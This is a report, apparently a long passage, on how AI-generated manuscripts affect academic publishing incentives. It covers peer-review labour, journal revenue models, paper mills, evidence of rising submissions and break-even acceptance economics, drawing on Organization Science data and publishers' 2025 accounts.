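# Incentives in academic publishing under AI-generated submissions: journal and conference revenue, review labour and research funding

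## How papers are reviewed, paid for and counted

Researchers usually publish their findings as articles in journals and, in computer science, as papers at conferences. Before most of these papers appear, other researchers in the same field read them and advise on whether they are good enough to publish, a practice called peer review. Universities and funding bodies look at published papers when deciding whom to hire, promote or fund.

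Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, which write fluent text on request, have made manuscripts much easier to produce. *More Versus Better, Part III*, an essay by the AI task force of the management journal *Organization Science*, reports that submissions to the journal have risen 42 percent since ChatGPT's launch. Some researchers suspect that journals and conferences are in no hurry to limit submissions, because more papers bring in more income and other people do the reviewing. Whether they are right depends on who does which job on a paper, who pays for it, and what authors get out of it. The same questions arise for preprint servers, where authors post papers without waiting for peer review. "Venue" here means a journal, conference or preprint server.

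### From submission to publication

Authors can submit a manuscript to only one journal at a time, because editors treat simultaneous submission as misconduct. A rejection therefore delays publication by weeks or months, and authors who doubt their chances at a famous journal often settle for a less prestigious one. Bergstrom and Gross (2025), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, treat this self-screening as part of how peer review works. By choosing where to submit, authors reveal what they privately think of their paper before any reviewer reads it.

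The manuscript goes first to the journal's editorial office, where paid staff or contractors check that all the figures are included and the files meet the journal's rules. Many publishers now also run software that looks for plagiarism and signs of fraud. One pharmacology journal rejects 10 to 15 percent of its submissions over ethical concerns before assessing them in any other way, according to its current and former editors-in-chief (Zimmer and Bousquet, 2026, *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*).

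An editor then decides whether the paper deserves reviewers' time. At most journals the editor is an academic who does the job alongside a university post, for a modest stipend or no pay. A few journals, including Nature, employ full-time editors. The editor can reject the paper without outside review, which is called a desk rejection and is by far the quickest way to dispose of a weak paper. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, guesses from experience as a journal editor that finding reviewers, collecting their reports and reaching a first decision takes about 20 times as long as a desk rejection, not counting the reviewers' own time.

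Papers that pass initial screening go to two or more experts. Zimmer and Bousquet write that journals often contact 30 or 40 people to find two reviewers. Each reviewer reads the manuscript and reports on its strengths and faults, typically within about two weeks if the journal follows the timetable in PLOS's *Publication process*. Reviewers are rarely paid. In the survey behind *Scientific sinkhole*, 87.5 percent of respondents had never received any compensation for reviewing. People review out of a sense of duty to their field and to keep up with new work. Their universities pay their salaries but often do not recognise reviewing as part of the job.

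After receiving the reviewers' reports, the editor can reject the paper, accept it, or ask the authors to revise it and respond to the criticisms, according to Springer Nature's guide *How to peer review*. Accepted papers have usually been revised first, and *A billion-dollar donation*, an estimate of the value of reviewers' time, reports that a paper typically goes through several rounds of review before acceptance. The publisher's production staff then prepare the accepted paper for publication and register it in the databases that other researchers search.

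Authors usually take a rejected paper to another journal, where new reviewers may start from scratch, or the publisher offers to pass it to one of its less selective journals, an arrangement publishers call a cascade. Tim Vines, a former managing editor of the journal *Molecular Ecology*, explains in *Manuscript Submissions Are Up, That’s Good, Right?* (2025), a post on the publishing industry blog The Scholarly Kitchen, that a cascade is meant to get the paper published somewhere in the publisher's portfolio, so that a publication fee recovers the money spent on handling it. Vines roughly estimates that a desk rejection costs the journal about $20, a rejection after review $100, and an acceptance $250 before production. He suspects that all three figures are too low, and they cover only the journal's own spending, not the reviewers' time.

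In computer science, the leading conferences are as important as journals are in other fields. Each receives thousands of papers at a fixed deadline, and volunteers from academia and industry run the selection. There is often no second round of review. Bergstrom and Gross note that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, limits the reviewing load by disallowing revision and re-review. Preprint servers skip peer review altogether. At arXiv, the main one for physics, mathematics and computer science, moderators check that a submission is plausible research in the right category before the server posts it.

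### Where the money comes from

Venues draw on several kinds of income, and a rise in paper numbers affects each one differently.

| Source of income | Who pays, and for what | What the income depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Libraries, for access to a journal or a package of journals | Readers, through the libraries that buy access for them |
| Article processing charge (APC) | Authors, their universities or their funders, to make an accepted article free to read | Papers accepted |
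| Read-and-publish agreement | A library or group of libraries, for reading and open publishing under one contract | Readers and papers accepted, in a mix that each contract sets |
| Submission fee | Authors, for each attempt, successful or not | Papers submitted |
| Conference registration | The people who attend, including authors presenting papers | Attendees |
| Conference sponsorship | Companies, for exhibition space and contact with attendees | Attendees, and how keen companies are to reach them |

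An APC is the clearest example of volume-based revenue, meaning income that rises with the number of papers a venue publishes or handles. *The NIH 2025 Public Access Policy*, an analysis of the US rule that makes publicly funded medical research free to read as soon as it is published, reports that the charge now exceeds $3,000 at many selective journals and can reach $12,000 or more. Journals collect it only on the papers they accept. Rejected manuscripts also take staff time, so the fees from accepted papers pay for handling them too.

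Subscription revenue is not directly tied to the number of articles a journal publishes. The library pays a lump sum for a package of journals, so one more article brings the publisher no extra payment that year. Many subscription journals are "hybrids", which also let an author pay an APC to make a single article free to read. Libraries were therefore paying for access while their own researchers paid APCs to the same publishers, and they began to negotiate both in a single contract, known as a read-and-publish agreement. ESAC's *Transformative Agreements*, a guide from an initiative that promotes these contracts, explains that some set aside part of the price as a reading fee, while recent ones pay the publisher in direct proportion to the number of articles published. Two journals covered by read-and-publish agreements can therefore face quite different incentives.

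Submission fees are the only income in the table that a journal earns on a paper it rejects, and most journals do not charge them. Vines attributes this to how publishers measure success. If the number of submissions is a performance target, publishers will see anything that might send an author elsewhere as a risk, whether it is a fee or a simple automated check.

Conferences usually require at least one author per accepted paper to register, so their registration income depends partly on how many papers they accept. The preprint server arXiv charges neither authors nor readers. Universities, foundations and donors fund it, so a large increase in new papers raises its costs without bringing in fees.

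### Why authors want papers, and who sells them

Researchers earn nothing directly from a journal article and may have to pay to publish it. But promotion, job security and grants all depend heavily on publications, writes McKenna, a South African professor of higher education research, in the opinion piece *AI is eating the academic publishing industry alive*. McKenna adds that some universities award professorships to people with a set number of articles on their CV. Some institutions pay cash bonuses for papers. In South Africa, the state pays public universities a subsidy for every article in a journal on an approved list, so the universities also gain when their researchers publish more. A publication-count incentive is any such arrangement in which pay, promotion, subsidy or funding rises with the number of papers.

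Such incentives change what people write, for example by encouraging "salami-slicing", or cutting a single study into several thin papers. In *Quality Over Quantity*, Taubenheim and Hands (2026) count this among the "rational responses" to a system that rewards output. Both work for a company that runs peer review for publishers, so they see the results firsthand.

Other authors buy their papers from paper mills, which Byrne, Abalkina and colleagues (2024) define in *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* as covert businesses that supply low-quality or fabricated manuscripts to paying clients. Some mills sell a whole manuscript to an existing group of authors, while others sell individual places on the author list, before or after a journal has accepted the paper. According to Zimmer and Bousquet, the first and last places cost the most because they carry the most prestige,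 and prices rise after acceptance. Mills may also arrange favourable reviews or sell citations. One mill that Byrne and colleagues describe accounted for 450 publications, with more than 800 named authors from 300 universities.

Nobody knows how much of the literature comes from paper mills. Byrne and colleagues cite an estimate that mills produced 2 to 46 percent of the manuscripts journals received from 2019 to 2021. The range is too wide to show much more than that the problem is real, and it covers years before ChatGPT existed. Mills used to employ people with doctorates to write the manuscripts, which language models can now do.

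### What a venue might restrict

Paper mills should be distinguished from AI use, because people can write a mill's papers without AI, and a language model can write up an honest experiment. An AI-assisted submission is a manuscript whose authors used a language model for some of the research or writing, for example to correct their English or write analysis code. An AI-generated submission is one whose text a language model produced mostly or wholly. Both terms describe how a paper was produced, not whether its findings are true.

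The line between them is blurry in practice, and publishers have only recently tried to standardise it. STM's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), from the international association of scholarly publishers, sorts the uses of AI into types and leaves each publisher to decide which uses to allow and which ones authors must declare. Few people in the industry want a complete ban. Taubenheim and Hands call one "neither realistic nor useful", since many researchers, including scientists writing in a second language, have legitimate reasons to use these tools.

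Venues can also restrict what authors and reviewers do. arXiv threatens to suspend for a year anyone who submits unchecked output from a language model, such as references to papers that do not exist, CERN Courier (2026) reported in July. The server has since capped individual submissions, according to *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* (Jones, 2026). *Fighting Fire with Fire* explains that several journals and publishers limit reviewers' use of AI tools because they worry about confidentiality, accountability and accuracy. Limiting submissions may reduce a venue's income from fees, whereas limiting AI-written reviews turns no papers away but may make reviewers slower and harder to find.

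A disclosure rule may also have no effect if editors don't enforce it. Munger recently received three review requests in two months for papers that seemed to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All came from reputable journals that required authors to disclose AI use, but the disclosures were missing or incomplete. Munger told the editors, who replied that they would take no action, and in some cases that the publisher had ruled out formal enforcement. This is one reviewer's experience, and Munger identified the AI prose by eye. Still, "slow to restrict" can describe a venue with a strict policy that nobody applies as well as a venue with no policy.

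### The claim in four premises

Parts of the argument about money circulate widely. *The artificial intelligence revolution*, an essay in a physiology journal, contends that APCs push publishers towards quantity over quality. When the US National Institutes of Health asked the public about limits on publication costs, 96 of the 914 comments that *Should NIH restrict the use of grant funds for publication costs?* analysed complained of unpaid reviewing or editing, often pointing to the fees that publishers collect meanwhile. Put together, the claim runs as follows:

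1. AI lowers the cost of producing a manuscript.
2. Venues gain from volume.
3. The cost of review falls on others, chiefly unpaid reviewers and the universities that employ them.
4. Employers and funders reward publication counts, so authors have good reason to turn cheap manuscripts into submissions.

The conclusion is that no single venue gains enough from restricting AI use to do it alone.

On this argument, a journal that decides to be strict pays for screening software and for staff to interpret the results. It turns away some papers that would have brought in an APC, and it may offend honest authors whom the software flags by mistake. It spares its reviewers some bad manuscripts, but they also review for its competitors, which can use the time saved. The rejected authors submit elsewhere. The journal therefore gets only part of the benefit of being strict, although it bears the whole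 cost. No one has to be cynical for this to happen, and every venue might be better off if all of them were strict.

The second premise depends on what "volume" and "gain" mean. "Volume" could mean papers submitted or papers accepted, and the difference is large for a journal funded by APCs. An AI-generated manuscript that the editor rejects at the desk costs the journal about $20, on Vines's figures, and earns nothing. The premise therefore requires a fair number of AI-generated papers to be accepted, at that journal or further down the publisher's cascade. "Gain" has to mean gain after losses. Taubenheim and Hands argue that publishers really sell credibility, and that each fraudulent paper adds to the cost of investigations and damages a journal's name. For the claim to hold, the income from extra papers must outweigh those losses, at least over the few years that a publisher's managers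 plan for.

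## What cheap manuscripts do to submissions and to signs of quality

Few people doubt that language models make manuscripts easier to write, but it is harder to show that journals receive more papers as a result, or worse ones, because journals rarely let anyone study what they reject. *Organization Science* is an exception. The four editors on its AI task force examined all 6,957 first-round submissions from January 2021 to February 2026 and the decisions on them.

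### One journal's submissions

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran the abstracts through Pangram, an AI detector that scores a text from 0 (human-written) to 100 percent (AI-generated). They treated abstracts scoring under 15 percent as human-written or nearly so, and those scoring over 70 percent as mostly AI-written. The score combines how much of the abstract looks AI-written with the detector's confidence, so a score of 40 percent does not mean that a model wrote 40 percent of the words.

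Nearly every abstract from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 scored as human, which suggests false alarms are rare. The editors also scored about 230 complete manuscripts. When an abstract scored high for AI text, the rest of the paper usually did too, but many papers with low-scoring abstracts had AI text further in. Checking only abstracts therefore probably undercounts AI writing. Pangram also cannot detect AI help with coding or background research.

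Submissions rose 42 percent from January 2022–November 2023 to January 2024–November 2025. The earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, so the figure is too low if AI was already adding papers in 2023. For comparison, the pandemic raised submissions by 20 percent.

The number of abstracts in the lowest AI band fell over these years, while growth in the higher bands offset that fall and accounted for the whole increase. Gartenberg and colleagues conclude that AI, rather than growth in the field or in the journal's reputation, is the main cause. The counts alone don't prove this, because if an author who would have submitted anyway now has Claude draft the abstract, the paper moves from the lowest band to a higher one without adding to the total. Still, the timing is consistent with their conclusion, and submissions with AI writing rose more at business schools that seem to reward publication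 counts.

The abstracts have also become harder to read. The editors measured this with Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on word and sentence length. The average score barely changed between 2013 and late 2022, then dropped. By January 2026 it was 1.28 standard deviations below its January 2021 level, roughly the distance from a typical abstract to one in the hardest tenth. Abstracts with high AI scores used longer words and more jargon, though they also hedged less and gave more specifics.

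Editors turned the most AI-written papers down far more often, as these outcomes for submissions since ChatGPT's release show:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk-rejected | Invited to revise and resubmit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The small advantage of the 15–30 percent band over the bottom band could easily be due to chance. Some papers sent to reviewers had no recorded outcome, including about a third of those in the top band, presumably because a decision was still pending. Excluding these papers barely changes the contrast in the last column, which becomes 3.5 percent for the top band and 12.4 percent for the bottom band.

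Gartenberg and colleagues think it unlikely that their fellow editors recognised the prose as AI-written. Hard-to-read prose was not the main reason for the rejections either. Among equally readable abstracts, those with an AI score of 100 percent were still about 27 percentage points more likely to be desk-rejected than those that scored zero. The gap shrinks to 19 points after accounting for teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries. Those teams use AI more, but it did not improve their chances, and editors desk-reject their papers much more often regardless of AI use.

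The most important qualification is that the AI score no longer predicts the editors' decision when papers by the same author are compared, while readability still does. Perhaps AI doesn't make a given author's papers worse, and authors with weaker papers rely on it more. The comparison also has less data, since it can only use authors who submitted several papers with different amounts of AI. Gartenberg and colleagues reply that the journal receives too many AI-written papers either way, which is a fair point about workload. But if the difference lies in the authors, an editor who used Pangram to screen for quality would be selecting partly on who wrote the paper.

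The journal has kept up by increasing its deputy editors from six to eleven and its active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. The journal has published very little heavily AI-written work, but some of it does get published elsewhere. Of the rejected papers in the top band, 1.9 percent had appeared in another journal, none of them in a selective one, compared with 0.8 percent in the bottom band. But 1.9 percent is only about eight papers, and most of the rejected manuscripts were probably still under review elsewhere.

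### Growth at other venues

Submissions are rising well beyond management research. Many journals use ScholarOne to receive and track manuscripts. Dahl, who runs it, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News?* (2026) that these journals received 33 percent more submissions in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17 percent the year before. ScholarOne's owner, Silverchair, says its products processed 3.86 million submissions in 2025.

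Submissions grew fastest at the smallest journals. They rose 81 percent at journals that had received fewer than 15 in the same quarter a year earlier, and 20 percent at those that had received more than 1,500. Dahl notes that people submitting low-effort AI papers might target journals with little capacity to screen them, but that research growing in new places would produce the same pattern. Part of the difference may also be statistical. Sorting journals by one quarter's count puts some in the smallest group only because they had a quiet quarter or had recently opened, and their submissions would have risen anyway. A smaller percentage increase at a large journal can also mean more extra papers to handle, since going from 14 submissions to 25 adds 11, while going from 1,500 to 1,800 adds 300.

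Editors on the system issued 1.69 desk rejections for every acceptance in 2022 and 2.49 in 2025. Desk rejections grew by 72 percent over those years, and all decisions by 43 percent. These figures imply that acceptances rose by only about 17 percent, which matters for any journal that earns its money from accepted papers.

These figures don't measure AI use, because ScholarOne counts manuscripts regardless of how people wrote them. Dahl also does not say whether the same journals were on the system in both years. Desk rejections could have risen because papers got weaker, because fraud checks improved, or because editors no longer expect to find reviewers. *The Pressure Point* (Hansen, 2026) reports that by November Silverchair was saying submissions had outpaced the capacity to review them. Silverchair has a commercial interest in the matter, since it sells journals the software for handling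 submissions.

Conferences have grown even faster, and their growth shows more clearly how much the choice of baseline matters. Machine learning was already booming when the number of papers reviewed at ICLR, a leading conference in the field, rose 43 percent for the 2023 meeting, whose deadline fell two months before ChatGPT came out. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) extends the growth trend from 2023 to 2025 and finds that the 2026 meeting was close to it, with 18,800 papers against an expected 17,200. The 2027 meeting is far above the trend, with 40,500 papers against an expected 26,400.

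In a longer series, the change comes earlier. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI in publishing, cites an estimate by Knight that ICLR submissions grew 25 percent a year before ChatGPT and 59 percent a year after it. The two analyses give different results for 2023 to 2026 mainly because they start from different years. Both are consistent with a surge by 2027, but neither can show how much of it is due to AI.

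### Do authors write more once they use AI?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) follows authors instead of venues, using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science). To build a detector of LLM use, the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT and compared word frequencies in the two versions. They counted an author as an adopter of LLMs from the month the detector first flagged one of that author's papers. Adopters then posted 36 percent more papers on arXiv, 53 percent more on bioRxiv and 60 percent more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted. Gains were generally largest for authors with Asian names, many of whom probably write in a second language.

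Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in how the original study dates adoption. The more papers an author posts in a month, the more likely the detector is to flag at least one, so "adoption" tends to fall in a busy month. The baseline is the month before, which by definition contains no flagged paper and so tends to have fewer papers than usual. When output then returns to normal, it looks like growth. In the simplest version of their model, if a detector flags a quarter of all papers at random, the baseline month holds three-quarters of an author's usual output, so the author appears to become a third more productive without changing anything.

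They tested this on real arXiv data by replacing the detector with rules unrelated to AI. Their reconstruction of the original analysis gave a rise of about 43 percent. Flagging abstracts that contained "data", "paper" or "find" gave about 45 percent, and flagging papers at random gave about 35 percent. Applying the original detector to 2020–2022 data, before ChatGPT existed, still gave about 12 percent.

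Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), the original team, accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that the distortion is real but say it is too small to explain the whole rise. When they flagged papers at random at the same rate as their detector, the detector's result was still about 13 percent higher than the random one, or 20 percent with a stricter threshold. They also used 2023 papers to identify adopters and compared the adopters' output in early 2024 with early 2022, which avoids the thin baseline month. Output rose by 17 or 25 percent, depending on the threshold, although this includes any general growth in posting. Their most cautious test, which includes future adopters in the comparison group, gives about 7 percent.

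So the association remains, but it is well below the original 36 percent for arXiv. As the team says, none of these methods shows that AI caused it, because people may start using AI just when they have more to write.

Other studies find a similar pattern, with similar weaknesses. Wang and colleagues cite a study of social scientists by Filimonovic and co-authors that links AI use to 15 percent higher output in 2023 and 36 percent in 2024. The link is weaker among scientists with US federal grants. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) finds that AI use was associated with somewhat more papers from National Institutes of Health grants, mostly not hits, and with no detectable increase from National Science Foundation grants. Funded projects need experiments as well as prose, so faster writing may help them less. All these estimates reflect the use of early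 AI models. The preprint data stop in June 2024, before models could reason at length or research the literature, and the effect could well be larger now.

### When polished prose stops being a good sign

More manuscripts would be less of a problem if editors could still spot the promising ones quickly. Good writing used to help them do this, because it took effort and suggested that the authors had been careful in the rest of their work. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still helps. They scored preprints for complexity, based on word and sentence length, and checked which ones had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

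More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal, which is a useful check because that set includes the rejected papers.

Kusumegi and colleagues measure complexity by reversing the Flesch Reading Ease score, so they treat as a traditional mark of serious work the same difficult prose that Gartenberg and colleagues count as worse writing. The management editors preferred readable abstracts, so the old link between difficult prose and good research may never have held everywhere. Both studies find that heavy AI use makes prose more complex without making the paper more likely to succeed. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a related change in 21 million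 abstracts, where vocabulary became sharply more complex in 2024 while sentence structure became simpler.

Editors report the same thing. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, said in Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a sheen: "they sound better, but the underlying argument isn't quite there". Reviewers may still respond to that sheen. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) covers about 150,000 ICLR reviews and finds that, among reviewers of the same paper, those who rate its presentation higher also tend to recommend it more strongly. Polish may sway them, or reviewers who like a paper may just score it higher on everything.

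Easy rewriting also weakens the software checks that journals run for copied text. Wang and colleagues describe a study in which Maupin and co-authors examined 3,465 papers based on a large US health survey and found that 411 were effectively redundant. In a separate demonstration, Maupin's team produced three differently worded manuscripts in about two hours each, and all three stayed below the similarity level that would trigger a warning. To catch such papers, an editor has to know the literature well enough to notice that the finding is old.

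### Achim's verification bottleneck

If editors can judge less from a paper's prose, they could ask authors for something harder to fake, such as another experiment or a larger dataset. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) uses an economic model of peer review to examine what happens when AI makes that extra work easy too.

In the model, researchers know how good their work is and the editor does not. The editor can see only a paper's "scope", roughly how much it attempts, and announces in advance how deeply reviewers will check a paper of each size. Authors want deep checking, because that is what turns a claim into established knowledge. Strong researchers have more to gain from it, since their claims are more likely to hold up. The editor can therefore reserve the deepest checking for ambitious papers and set the bar high enough that weaker researchers don't find it worth imitating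 them. This works as long as:

*what a weak researcher gains by imitating a strong one ≤ the extra cost of the larger paper*

In an invented example, a better review is worth 10 hours of work to a weak researcher. If each unit of scope takes that researcher 2 hours, an editor who requires 5 units removes any gain from imitating a stronger researcher. If AI cuts the time to 1 hour per unit, 5 units take only 5 hours, so imitation is worthwhile unless the editor requires 10 units. Meeting the requirement takes the weak researcher 10 hours in both cases, but reviewers now have to check 10 units instead of 5. At 0.1 hours per unit, they would have to check 100 units.

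Achim proves the general result that, for any fixed amount of reviewer time, once producing a manuscript takes little enough effort, the editor can no longer deter imitation while keeping the prize at its old size.

The editor can instead check strong papers less deeply and weak ones more deeply, so that there is less to gain from imitating a strong paper. This preserves scope but moves reviewers' hours to papers where they establish less. Or the editor can stop trying to distinguish the two groups and treat everyone alike. Achim assumes the editor always picks the best available option, and shows that beyond some level of technology, reviewers working the same number of hours still establish no more knowledge than before, and often less.

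The model treats reviewers as volunteers who give more time when each hour contributes more to science. As that contribution falls, they review less, which further reduces the total amount of checked knowledge. If 10 percent more reviewing would produce about 5 percent more checked knowledge, then under one standard assumption about the burden of reviewing, this response makes the original loss a third larger. The decline may level off once the editor treats everyone alike, or it may continue indefinitely, depending on how efficiently reviewers can check different kinds of work. The model holds the number of researchers fixed, so the effects of any flood of extra submissions would be additional.

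In the model, easier production does harm only because the editor can't see quality directly. If the editor could, weak researchers would gain nothing from a bigger paper, the editor would have no need to demand extra scope, and easier production would not reduce either reviewing or checked knowledge.

Achim also replies to the pessimistic version in the same paper. Checked knowledge is only part of what society gets from research, and when papers take less time and money to produce, researchers have more of both for other things. Those savings can outweigh the knowledge lost, so total welfare may rise or fall. If authors could buy reviewers' time at a market price, making papers easier to produce would never lower the highest attainable welfare and would usually raise it. Peer review has no such market, and paying reviewers by the hour would not guarantee careful reviewing.

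How far the model applies to real journals depends on two assumptions that may not last. The first is that AI makes papers easier to write but does not help reviewers check them. Software that verifies code or calculations would let reviewers establish more in each hour, and Achim shows that this would counteract the bottleneck. The second is that editors learn about quality mainly from scope. The evidence on prose does not settle this, because extra experiments take reviewers time to check and elegant sentences do not. Achim does not estimate how easy papers must become to produce before the decline begins.

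The desk decisions at *Organization Science* give some reason for optimism. Editors apparently saw something wrong with most of the heavily AI-written papers without knowing how the authors had produced them, and editors who can do that do not need to demand extra experiments as proof. But 144 of the 473 most AI-written papers still went out to reviewers, and the journal needed twice as many senior editors to keep up.

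## What a journal earns from one more paper

*Organization Science* had to recruit more editors to handle AI-written manuscripts, which it almost never published. A journal funded by article processing charges (APCs) could profit from the same manuscripts if it accepted enough of them.

### The break-even acceptance rate

Suppose a journal's only income is its APC. It receives S submissions and spends h on handling each one, whatever the outcome. It accepts a share a of them. Each accepted paper brings in the APC, p, and costs m to edit, typeset and host. Accepted papers therefore contribute aS(p − m), handling costs Sh, and the journal's surplus is:

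*S[a(p − m) − h]*

The part in square brackets is what the journal earns on an average submission. It is positive when a is greater than h/(p − m). The same expression applies to any class of submissions, such as heavily AI-written ones, if a is the acceptance rate for that class.

A hypothetical journal charges an APC of $2,500 and spends $100 handling each submission and another $600 publishing each accepted paper. Each acceptance earns it $1,900 before handling costs, so it breaks even on a group of manuscripts if it accepts about 5.3 percent of them. On 1,000 submissions, it gains $90,000 if it accepts 10 percent and loses $43,000 if it accepts 3 percent. The journal could reject 94 of every 100 AI-generated manuscripts and still make $1,400 on them.

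Quick desk rejection lowers the break-even rate further. At Vines's figures of $20 for a desk rejection and $100 for a rejection after review, a journal that desk-rejects 70 percent of a class of submissions and reviews the rest would spend about $44 per submission, for a break-even rate of 2.3 percent. Good triage spares reviewers, but it also makes it cheaper for the publisher to handle large numbers of weak manuscripts.

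The formula leaves out reviewers' time because the journal does not pay for it. If each submission took up $500 worth of reviewers' time and the journal had to pay for it, the break-even rate in the example would rise from 5.3 to 31.6 percent. Between those two rates, the journal profits from a class of papers even though the staff and reviewer time they use is worth more than the APCs they bring in.

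A shortage of reviewers can limit what a journal earns, even though reviewers are unpaid. Suppose the invented journal can find reviewers for 1,000 papers a year and accepts 30 percent of the stronger papers it sends out, but only 8 percent of the weaker ones. Each weaker paper reviewed in place of a stronger one then costs the journal $418 on average. Springer Nature, one of the largest journal publishers, warns investors in its *Combined Group Management Report* (2026) that more submissions may make editors and reviewers harder to find, which could delay reviews and limit growth in the number of articles it publishes. A publisher that is short of reviewers therefore has a financial reason to screen out weak manuscripts early, although not necessarily to discourage authors from sending them.

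### Subscriptions and reputation

For a subscription journal with a fixed number of pages, one more submission brings a loss instead of a gain. If libraries pay the journal F a year and it publishes N papers, its surplus is F − Nm − Sh. An extra submission affects only the last term, so in the example it costs the journal $100 and earns nothing. More submissions may give the editors a better choice of papers, which helps to keep subscribers, but not much if very few of the extra papers are good. The editors therefore have a financial reason to restrict AI-generated submissions.

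Few publishers are in quite this position now. Online journals have no page limit, and publishers can point to a growing number of articles when they renegotiate a contract. Springer Nature says its contracted research income, which includes subscriptions and read-and-publish agreements, grew in 2025 mainly because it published more articles.

An APC journal also has a reputation to protect. Suppose that a share q of the papers it accepts from some class later turn out to be fraudulent or worthless, and that each of these costs the journal L in investigations, lost authors and lost subscribers. The surplus becomes:

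*S[a(p − m − qL) − h]*

At a 10 percent acceptance rate, the class is profitable for the invented journal as long as bad papers cost it less than an average of $900 per accepted paper. If one accepted paper in a hundred is bad, that allows a cost of up to $90,000 for each bad paper.

That version treats every bad paper as equally harmful, but the damage probably increases in sudden jumps. The first fifty bad papers may take up some staff time and embarrass the journal, and the next fifty may get it removed from a database that its authors care about. The journal also collects the APC on acceptance, while the damage may take years to appear. A manager who expects to have left by then will give that damage less weight than the formula does.

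### What the publishers' accounts show

The large publishers received many more manuscripts in 2025. Elsevier, the biggest journal publisher, received more than 4.2 million, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of its parent company, RELX, up from the 3.5 million Achim gives for 2024. Springer Nature reports 3.1 million, up from the 2.3 million that Knowledgespeak's *Springer Nature reports growth in open access and AI-powered publishing enhancements* gives for 2024. Wiley, whose financial year ends in April, reported 19 percent more submissions and 8 percent more articles for fiscal 2025, according to MarketBeat's *John Wiley & Sons Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. A year later, it announced record submissions and output in *Research and AI Momentum, Record Margins and Cash Flow Growth* (2026).

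MarketBeat's *Relx Q4 Earnings Call Highlights* reports the growth in published articles at Elsevier, and *Springer Nature reports “strong” 2025 growth in full-year results* (2026), from the trade site Research Information, gives the figure for Springer Nature. Research Information's *Wiley research business grows as publisher hails ‘breakout year’* reports Wiley's revenue growth.

| Publisher and year | Submissions | Articles published | Revenue |
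|---|---|---|---|
| Elsevier, 2025 | Over 4.2 million, up about 20% | Over 795,000, up 10% | £2,714 million, up 5% |
| Springer Nature, 2025 (revenue for research publishing only) | 3.1 million, up over 30% | 539,000, up over 12% | €1,517 million, up 7.4% |
| Wiley, year to April 2025 | Up 19% | Up 8% | |
| Wiley, year to April 2026 (revenue for research publishing only) | Record | Record | Up 5% |

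The revenue growth figures for Elsevier and Springer Nature exclude currency movements and acquisitions. Elsevier's revenue includes sales of databases and clinical tools, which depend little on how many papers it publishes.

At all three companies, submissions grew at least twice as fast as published articles, and at the two largest, articles grew faster than revenue. A surge in manuscripts therefore produces much weaker growth in the publisher's income. The publishers are also rejecting a larger share of submissions. Elsevier and Springer Nature each published about 21 articles per 100 submissions in 2024, but in 2025 Elsevier published 19 and Springer Nature 17.

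An even smaller share of the extra manuscripts was published. Springer Nature received about 800,000 more submissions than the year before and published about 57,000 more articles, or 7 for every 100 extra submissions. At Elsevier it was about 10. These ratios suggest that the growth in submissions yielded relatively few extra articles, but they are not true acceptance rates. A paper submitted in late 2025 might appear in 2026, and authors who would have submitted anyway may have written better or worse papers than before.

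Only open-access articles bring in an APC, so the yield to use in the formula is lower. Springer Nature published 288,419 open-access articles, up 20 percent, and RELX reports over 285,000 for Elsevier, up nearly 14 percent. That is roughly 6 extra open-access articles per 100 extra submissions at Springer Nature and 5 at Elsevier. At the invented prices, the growth would have done little better than break even. Neither company publishes its cost per submission, so the accounts don't show whether the extra manuscripts covered their costs.

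Profits grew in 2025 despite any extra handling cost. In Elsevier's division, adjusted operating profit rose 7 percent to £1,035 million, about 38 percent of revenue. In Springer Nature's research business, it rose 9.9 percent to €486 million, about 32 percent of revenue. Both companies attribute the growth partly to other factors, such as cost control and, at Elsevier, sales of analytical tools. But if a flood of manuscripts were a serious financial burden on the largest publishers, it should have started to show that year.

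Part of the explanation may be the cascade, which keeps some rejected papers with the publisher. In the example, the journal loses $43 per submission on a class of papers with a 3 percent acceptance rate. If half the rejected authors agree to transfer their papers to a sister journal with the same costs and APC, and that journal accepts 20 percent of the transferred papers, the publisher accepts 12.7 percent of the class in total. Even after paying for the second round of handling, it gains $93 per original submission.

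Springer Nature's software made 586,000 automated transfer recommendations, and the company cites an increase in successful transfers as one reason for its growth. RELX describes Elsevier's priority as "finding a home for every sound science article submitted". That policy is scientifically reasonable, because a correct but unexciting result is still worth recording, and it also gives the publisher several chances to earn money from a manuscript. Elsevier opened 75 fully open-access journals in 2025 and Springer Nature opened 48, which gives both companies more places to send rejected papers.

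### How much of the income depends on volume

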